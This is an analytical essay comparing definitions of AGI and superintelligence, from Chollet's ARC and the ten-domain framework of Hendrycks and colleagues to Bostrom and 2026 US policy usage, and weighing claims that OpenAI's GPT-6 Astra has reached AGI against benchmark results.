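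An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to draw the output, including choosing its height and width. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the test-taker has three attempts.

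Chollet controlled for priors by leaving words, arrows and pictures of real objects out of the tasks. Solving them should take only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which humans probably have from birth. It consists of the understanding that the world is made up of lasting objects and that some things act towards goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. He controlled for experience by giving every test-taker the same few demonstrations. He also made each task different and kept 200 of the original 1,000 private, so that tasks would be new to developers as well as to their systems. He wrote most of them by hand, because a developer who worked out how a program generated the tasks could produce unlimited practice material.

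Three people with high IQs tried the tasks, and at least one of them solved each task. This shows the tasks are solvable, but is little evidence of how well most people would do. In 2019 no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to make progress on ARC. According to *PotARCin* (2026), AI systems have since nearly saturated the first version, which is why its makers released two successors.

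But a high score on ARC doesn't by itself show high intelligence in Chollet's sense. The test fixes the number of demonstrations, but it can't control what a system already knows. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a language model trained on much of the internet surely has them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. This supports Chollet's general point about efficiency, but it compares the cost of running systems, whereas his formula counts information.

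A system might also produce a correct grid without fully grasping the rule. *PotARCin* therefore examines whether a system that solves an ARC task can reuse the rule in closely related applications, as a person who understood it could.

Another objection is that ARC is too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet expected a system with human-level results on ARC to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this "highly speculative" and acknowledged that no one had established whether ARC scores predict anything else. The objection is therefore strong against using ARC as the criterion for AGI, but weaker against the definition itself, since other tests could apply it equally well. Chollet himself suggested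 training a system on one video game, then measuring how much practice it needs to master new games of the same kind.

François Chollet didn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence.

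### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This definition compares the AI with a single person, whereas no single person could meet Google DeepMind's standard for "Competent AGI". It deliberately leaves out economic value and physical skills.

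Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide which abilities count towards AGI. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of research on test results. People who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others, and the theory uses these correlations to sort human abilities into broad groups and narrower ones within them. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten domains worth 10 per cent each, and a total score of 100 per cent means AGI.

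| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

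GPT-4, as Hendrycks and colleagues assessed it, scores zero in four domains, for different reasons. It couldn't process images or sound, so it scores zero in vision and hearing. In reasoning, it scores zero on tasks it could at least attempt, such as logical deduction and planning.

GPT-5 scores zero only in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Typical tasks are recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or applying a formatting rule a team agreed on earlier in the week. Developers often work around this weakness by giving a model very long texts to read each time, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive, don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and make a system look more general than it is.

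Both models also get only 4 of the 10 per cent available for retrieval. They get 4 of the 6 per cent for recalling ideas and words quickly, and none of the 4 per cent for avoiding made-up facts.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Legg and Hutter objected to this kind of approach long before anyone applied it to language models. IQ tests are designed on the assumption that the person taking them isn't just a collection of algorithms for answering common IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about people, but a computer could contain separate programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies. It could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

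Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial reply. Their definition consists of task descriptions with example questions, and they don't treat success on the examples as proof that a system can do the task. They recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones, in case a company has trained its model on the test. Testers can also switch to better tests when they become available.

This helps against memorised answers, but it's harder to know how far a machine's score applies beyond the test. Human abilities are correlated, so a person's good result on a few reasoning puzzles is evidence about many problems that weren't on the test. The ten domains come from correlations among people, and we can't assume that the same ones hold for machines. GPT-4's results are a reason for doubt, since a person who got 8 out of 10 for general knowledge would be very unlikely to get zero for both reasoning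 and storing new memories. The scores are best read as results on the listed abilities, and as much weaker evidence about anything else than the same scores would be for a person.

### What an average hides

A total score can also hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with a total of 90 per cent might have no long-term memory storage, and so have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten individual scores along with the total.

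The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can fully make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean would instead multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. Suppose one system scores 90 per cent in every domain, and another scores 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Both have an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent. The first system's geometric mean is also 90 per cent, but the second's is zero because one of its scores is zero.

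The geometric mean is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not reflect any of the progress between them. It could also change sharply because of a grader's decision on one small question. If GPT-5 had earned just 1 per cent of the points for memory storage, its total would have risen from 57 to 57.1 per cent, while its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 39 per cent.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats both as members of one family of averages, calculated by raising each score to a power p, taking the mean and undoing the power. A p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest of the ten scores as p becomes very large and negative. The paper proposes calculating the average over a range of values of p and combining the results, so that a system with an uneven profile loses points without falling straight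 to zero. A p of 0.5, for example, gives about 15 per cent for GPT-4 and 49 per cent for GPT-5. The combined score is a reasonable compromise for someone who needs a single number, but the choice of range is another judgement about how much one ability can make up for another.

### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

All these scores depend on which tasks count and how much. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that this is unavoidable, because "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until we specify a set of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. He also objects to "human-level", because people differ widely and there is no standard list of tasks on which to compare a machine with them.

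His proof that generality depends on the distribution of tasks uses a system that does better at one task than at another. If the required standard lies between the two results, the system passes under a distribution containing only the first task and fails under one containing only the second. The proof is valid, but nobody would call a distribution with a single task a test of generality. It would be more worrying if reasonable distributions gave different results.

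The published GPT-5 scores suggest that the choice of weights can change the total considerably. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together make up 60 per cent of the total, with the other seven domains sharing the rest equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to 74 per cent. If those three make up only 10 per cent, it falls to 46 per cent. The first weighting might suit an office that mostly handles documents, and the second might suit a job that depends on seeing, hearing and remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that weightings other than their own could be reasonable.

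Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, but his proof doesn't support that. Suppose a definition allows failure at 5 per cent of tasks, and a system fails at 1 per cent. If we replace 2 per cent of the tasks with ones it can't do, it fails at about 3 per cent and still qualifies. The proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows.

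The relativity argument is therefore a much stronger objection to claims about AGI that don't specify any tasks than to the three definitions above. Chollet had already defined intelligence relative to a scope, and Hendrycks and colleagues choose their tasks and weights openly. Legg and Hutter wanted a universal measure, but theirs also depends on a particular choice of weights, which favors simple environments. Because of this weighting, Legg and Hutter say their measure is not subject to the theorem that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted the same.

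Majumdar shows that for any finite set of tasks, the highest average performance we can guarantee for every distribution over those tasks is the system's performance on its worst task. If we treat the ten domains as the tasks, GPT-5's guaranteed average is zero because it scores zero on storing new memories, and it would stay at zero however much the model improved in the other nine domains.

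## Superintelligence: how far above humans, and above which humans

Definitions of AGI put the threshold at or near human level. Superintelligence is above that level, so a definition must also specify which humans a system has to beat and by how much. Most definitions are loose about which humans they mean and describe the margin with an adverb such as "far" or "greatly".

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

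The best-known early definition comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

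This definition requires more than Good's argument needs. A machine that far surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same process, even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. But the definition also requires too little, because it compares the machine with individual people. Thousands of people in many firms design a modern computer chip together, so a machine could be cleverer than any one of them and still make slower progress than the industry as a whole. An explosion would follow only if the machine, perhaps with many copies of itself, could make faster progress than the industry.

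The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual word. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. "Practically every" allows exceptions that Good's "all" does not. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) lists possible examples, including a program on one computer, a network of computers and a human brain with extra circuitry. Superintelligence in his sense doesn't have to be artificial or conscious.

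In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording slightly, to an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He also described three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A copy of a human brain running 10,000 times faster could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. It does best on problems that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better. Its advantage over us might be like ours over a dog, which wouldn't learn algebra even if its brain ran a thousand times faster.

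Bostrom argued that each form could eventually build the other two, so in the long run all three could achieve the same things. But they differ in what they can do right away, which is what a test measures.

### Newer definitions

Morris and colleagues write that a general system at Level 5, the top of Google DeepMind's scale, might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) in its model for forecasting AI development by comparing it with both the best humans and the median professional.

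Two other definitions come from people who want to stop superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building it would lead to human extinction. In a December 2025 podcast interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test based on particular jobs.

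| Definition | Tasks | Humans to beat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any individual | Far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | Much |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, not specified further | Greatly |
| Google DeepMind, Level 5 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | All humans | Any |
| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best humans | Twice the best humans' lead over the median professional |
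| Statement on Superintelligence | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significantly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost every kind of problem in predicting events or steering them | Any human | Much |
| Altman, December 2025 | Being US president, running a major company, running a very large scientific laboratory | Any person, even one with AI's help | Any |

### "All" and "virtually all"

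No system could far surpass humans at "all" tasks if we took the word literally. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can reliably beat a competent adult at it. Yudkowsky and Soares exempt problems where there isn't room to do much better than people. "Virtually all" exempts these problems too, but it also allows the system to be bad at some other tasks.

Beating humans at "virtually all" cognitive tasks is close to beating them at "all" only if the other tasks don't depend on the ones the system fails. Suppose a system beats the best human at 990 of 1,000 cognitive tasks. If the other ten are things like writing limericks and judging dog shows, most people would still call it superintelligent. But if one of the ten is learning from last week's mistakes, the system could lose to people at most real work, because almost every long project includes that task.

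### One expert, a team, or everyone

"The best human" usually means a different person for each task, so a system that beat the best human at every task would be far more capable overall than any individual. But the comparison is still with one person at a time. No physicist could have designed the Large Hadron Collider alone, so a system might outperform each physicist individually and still be unable to do what a few thousand of them did together.

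None of the definitions in the table explicitly requires a system to outperform an organisation or humanity as a whole. Bostrom's description of collective superintelligence comes closest, because the "existing systems" that a collective superintelligence must outperform include companies and scientific communities. This matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear that a superintelligence would defeat humanity but whose definition only requires it to be much more capable than any single human. Their argument therefore needs a further claim, such as that the system could run quickly in many copies or invent technology that people couldn't counter.

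Altman compares superintelligence with a person who has AI's help, which seems a stricter standard than a person working alone. If that person may use the same system, they can let it make every decision and do exactly as well as it does, so the system can't beat them. The test works only if the person has a weaker AI or has to make some of the decisions personally. Chess shows how the second version could work. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, strong players working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse.

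The jobs he chose also make the test hard to run. The US Constitution doesn't allow a machine to be president, and a country has only one president at a time, so we can't see what another president would have done in the same crisis. A simulation could give the system and experienced politicians the same decisions to make, but people would have to agree on which decisions were better.

Altman had given an easier standard three months earlier. He told the newspaper Die Welt that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it could make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). A system that excelled at chemistry but could do nothing else could meet this standard. Telescopes also help people make discoveries they couldn't make on their own, so applying the standard requires a rule for deciding who, or what, made the discovery.

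### How large a margin?

Google DeepMind's Level 5 has no minimum margin over the best human. If the best human gets 95 out of 100 on every task and a system gets 96, the system qualifies. It probably wouldn't qualify under Good's or Bostrom's definition, but neither of them said what score would be enough.

Under the AI Futures Project's definition, an ASI's lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In chess, for example, if the median professional is rated 2,500 and the best human 2,850, the best human leads by 350 points. An ASI would then need to lead the best human by 700 points, with a rating of 3,550. Under the standard rating formula, it would take about 98 per cent of the points in a match against the best human.

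The rule is harder to apply to tasks that have no such scale. Suppose the median doctor gets 90 per cent of diagnoses right and the best doctor gets 97. The best doctor leads by 7 points, so an ASI would have to lead the best doctor by 14 and score 111 per cent, which is impossible. We could compare error rates instead. The best doctor makes 3 errors per 100 diagnoses and the median doctor makes 10, a ratio of 0.3. Doubling the lead on this scale means multiplying the best doctor's error rate by 0.3 twice, which gives 0.27 errors per 100 diagnoses. The result depends on the scale, so a numerical margin means little until someone also chooses one.

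### Does strict AGI turn into superintelligence?

A strict definition of AGI requires a system to match humans at every cognitive task. AI systems reach human level at some tasks years before others, so by the time a system catches up at its weakest task, it will already have passed humans at the rest. The first system to meet the strict definition would therefore already be superintelligent, with no period of merely human-level AI beforehand.

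This argument depends on measuring AGI and superintelligence against the same humans. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and on each the median skilled adult scores 100 and the best human scores 150. A system has just reached 100 on its weakest task. It scores above 150 on 12 tasks and between 100 and 150 on the other eight. It is an AGI if AGI means matching the median skilled adult at everything, but it beats the best human at only 60 per cent of the tasks.

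Now suppose AGI means matching the best human at everything. The system qualifies when its weakest task reaches 150, and by then it may score above 150 on the other 19. It would then beat the best human at 95 per cent of the tasks, which many people would call "virtually all". So the argument is much stronger when AGI is defined by the best humans rather than typical ones. But the system only matches the best human at its weakest task, so it fails a definition of superintelligence that requires beating the best human at all tasks.

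The argument also assumes that the system leads by a wide margin elsewhere. The evidence for unevenness is good, but it is mostly about weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics, for example, but their scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it doesn't measure how far above human level the model is. Large leads are possible, since programs like Stockfish play chess far better than any human, but these programs are narrow.

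AI's lead over humans might stay small in some areas. Tasks such as transcribing clear speech leave little room to improve on a careful human. Language models also learn many of their skills from text that people wrote, which could keep some of those skills near the level of good human writers. But developers can train a system by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and human examples don't limit its progress there. A strict AGI would therefore probably have large leads in some fields and small ones in others, and might not meet definitions of superintelligence that require a large lead in virtually all fields.

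The argument also depends on the system keeping its earlier strengths as it improves elsewhere. Training a model on new tasks can make it worse at old ones, but developers test for this and can combine several models in one system, so the problem is unlikely to weaken the argument much.

The gap between AGI and superintelligence could be short if a single weakness holds a system back on many tasks. Suppose a system reasons better than any human but can't remember what it did last week. It is superhuman at problems that take an hour but worse than a junior office worker at jobs that take a month. If its developers solve the memory problem, its month-long work might jump from below human level to far above it in a single new version. The system might then meet even a fairly lenient definition of AGI, one that counts whole jobs, only shortly before it reaches superintelligence. If the remaining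 weaknesses are unrelated and developers fix them one at a time, the gap could last for years.

### Ten thousand fast copies

Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence don't require any idea that a human couldn't have had. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system that is as good as a skilled professional. Each copy works 20 times as fast as a person and never stops. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while each copy does 24 × 365 × 20 = 175,200 hours' worth of human work, or 87.6 person-years. Together, the copies do 876,000 person-years of work a year.

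Whether this makes them superintelligent depends on the work (all the projects are invented).

| Project | People | The 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Review a huge archive of separate contracts (50,000 person-years) | 5,000 lawyers take 10 years | 3 weeks |
| Write a proof in which each step depends on the last (10 person-years) | One mathematician takes 10 years | 6 weeks |
| Develop a drug, with 1 year of thinking and 3 years of waiting for patients' results | One researcher takes 4 years | 3 years and 4 days |
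| Find an idea that a researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having in any year | 1,000 researchers take 100 years on average | 6 weeks on average, or never |

Thinking faster and running more copies both help with the contracts. Only thinking faster helps with the proof, because each step has to be finished before the next can start. Neither helps much with the drug, because patients would take just as long to recover.

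The rare idea shows the difference between quantity and quality. If the copies' attempts are independent, they should find it about nine times a year. But because the copies are identical, they may all miss it for the same reason, in which case running more of them doesn't help. Someone also has to recognise the right idea among hundreds of thousands of wrong ones. A crowd can lose to one exceptional person. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, won a game against more than 50,000 people who could discuss their moves and voted on them over the internet.

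By Bostrom's definitions, the copies could reasonably be called a speed or collective superintelligence, though 20 times human speed may not be "much faster" in his sense. They are not a quality superintelligence. Google DeepMind's Level 5 requires doing tasks better than any human, so the copies would qualify only if finishing sooner counts as performing better. Compared with humanity as a whole, 10,000 copies are far too few, since it would take about 11.4 million to match the working hours of a billion people. The owner could reach that number by buying more computers, without improving the system.

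### How governments used the word in 2026

In September 2026, the US government began using "superintelligence" to mean AI of any kind. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used "superintelligence" at the Security Council the next day. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term.

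Trump made the change official on 29 September with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in most new documents. The order's definition, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, applies "Super Intelligence" to whatever the existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter meets this definition, which doesn't require a system to outperform any group of humans by any margin.

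The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider, one that reflects the abilities of current systems, such as amplifying human ingenuity. Such a definition again wouldn't require a system to be better than people at anything. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress can change the statute. Trump later said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge.

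On the same day as the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement covering companies that develop and deploy frontier (most advanced) models. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The long extracts in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* contain no definition of superintelligence. The promises don't need one because they apply to the companies' frontier models whether or not those models outperform any human. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026.

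The talks between the United States and China don't have an agreed name, let alone an agreed definition. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Under the executive order, the term "super intelligence" covers all AI, so the force's work isn't limited to systems that outperform humans.

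Bills in Congress use "superintelligence" in a sense closer to its older one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 that would ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that could easily be modified to do so, and any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

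This definition would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, because a system only has to match humans to meet it. It might also cover existing systems, since "a broad range" could mean much less than "virtually all", and the summary doesn't specify which humans count. The part about disempowerment depends on what a system could do to people rather than on how it compares with them. A system with large gaps in its abilities could therefore meet that part if it were strong in the abilities needed to disempower people.

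The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the proposed ban as covering AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields. A system exactly at human level would be illegal under the sponsors' summary, but under the newspaper's description it would be legal unless it could disempower humanity. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, defines artificial superintelligence by both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket's summary. If both are required, a system that outperformed every human but worked only when someone gave it a task might not count. Neither bill has become law.

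## Whether AGI has already been reached

Before Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence, several prominent people had already said that AGI exists, but few named a definition. The best-known claims are about GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra's published results can be compared with most definitions of AGI, but for many of those definitions, nobody has run the test that would show whether Astra meets them.

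### The claims

In the December 2025 podcast interview where he proposed his test for superintelligence, Sam Altman suggested that AGI might already have been reached without changing the world much so far. Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in Nature that human-level intelligence is already here. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either.

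Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made his claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. Fridman proposed counting an AI as AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth over $1 billion. According to Geo News (2026), Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." But he was applying an easier test than Fridman's. His examples were short-lived successes, such as an app that attracts millions of users, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

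OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more tentative about Astra. He told reporters that people might come to see one model as the arrival of AGI, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened that way.

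On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Nvidia had earlier defined AGI as a system that passes professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields with top-tier scores, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang didn't mention that standard in his post or, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, the billion-dollar company. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so Huang had a commercial reason to announce AGI. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

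### One model, two scores

The most striking evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Its simple turn-based games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games to provide a human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

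Astra has two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, because ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran it with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that Astra can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each reasoning-effort setting.

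| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra solves nearly everything at every setting, so it can evidently work out the rules of these games. The gap between the columns measures how much worse it does when it has to rely on its own notes. In the Standard harness, it does better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that doesn't reason in private puts more of its thinking into the notes, which it keeps.

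As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises, the same model produced both scores. But the Provider Adapter doesn't solve the games for Astra. It lets Astra remember its own thoughts, as a human player does. A person playing in the Standard condition would forget everything between moves except what was on a card, so 99.9 per cent is in this respect the fairer comparison with people.

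The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because all the models work under the same conditions. The choice of harness was already controversial in August, when OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent in the official one. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical set-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra can't yet do.

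Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. Under Chollet's definition, this efficiency matters more than the score, because he measures intelligence by how little experience a system needs.

Astra cost much more than a human tester, however. Its run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $18,800, whereas testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At that rate, a person would have to complete more than 1,000 games to earn $18,800, and the test has far fewer.

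Despite these results, ARC Prize writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes a similar point in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026). He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems and adapt to them, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

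### Work, reliability and memory

There is much less evidence about ordinary work. OpenAI says Astra can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form US employers use to report an employee's wages, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the draft is right.

Benchmarks are more informative. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results that OpenAI reported for Astra. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a command line. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, two other tests of work by AI agents.

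If Astra succeeded at 72.6 per cent of the tasks in someone's job and its errors were independent, it would get ten tasks in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time. Benchmark designers tend to choose difficult tasks, though, so Astra is probably more reliable than that at routine office work. Determining whether it outperforms people would also require human results on the same tasks.

Anecdotes point in the same direction but are weak evidence. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that GPT-5.6 moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Its successor, Astra, may need less help. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Doing an expert's work faster would still be substantial evidence of AGI under OpenAI's Charter,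 which doesn't mention creativity.

Whether Astra can keep learning after its training depends on what counts as learning. Brockman thinks that as long as a system adapts to what a user needs, it doesn't matter much whether it changes its internal parameters or writes its memories in a scratchpad. He said scratchpads have worked far better than OpenAI expected.

This is a reasonable position for anyone who defines AGI by results, but Astra's ARC scores are still much lower when it has only its notes. Even the Provider Adapter tests memory only within a game. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, haven't published a score for Astra.

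### Astra under each definition

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests of AGI and found that no test is generally accepted. It had results only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, and no direct tests of Astra for several other abilities.

It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI published a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model wrote the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it, so the proof isn't evidence of what Astra can do alone.

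AGI Society's list includes ten tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage proposed, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. The two would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Earlier GPT models' results | Probably met | A test of Astra itself |
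| Nvidia's professional exams | Record scores on several science and medical tests | Plausible | Results on certification exams in many fields |
| OpenAI's Charter | 41 to 73 per cent on four tests of agents' work | Not shown | Human scores on the same tasks, and a measure of "most" work |
| Google DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" | Wide range of tasks at or above the level of an unskilled person | Met | Nothing essential |
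| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | High scores in some fields | Not shown | Comparison with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems | Not shown | Nobel-level work in most other fields, and tasks lasting weeks |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | None | No verdict possible | A computable score and a threshold |
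| Learning any skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Better than the human baseline in most ARC-AGI-3 levels with one harness | Not shown | Skills outside the games |
| A well-educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published profile | Not shown | Scores in ten domains, especially long-term memory |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No full trial | Not shown | Eight successes |
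| Running a $1 billion company | None | Not shown | Such a company |

Most of the verdicts are "not shown", and a tester could change several of them by giving Astra and a group of skilled adults the same tasks.

### Newer models

These verdicts apply to the September version of Astra. By late November, OpenAI had released version 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, and Anthropic had a new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

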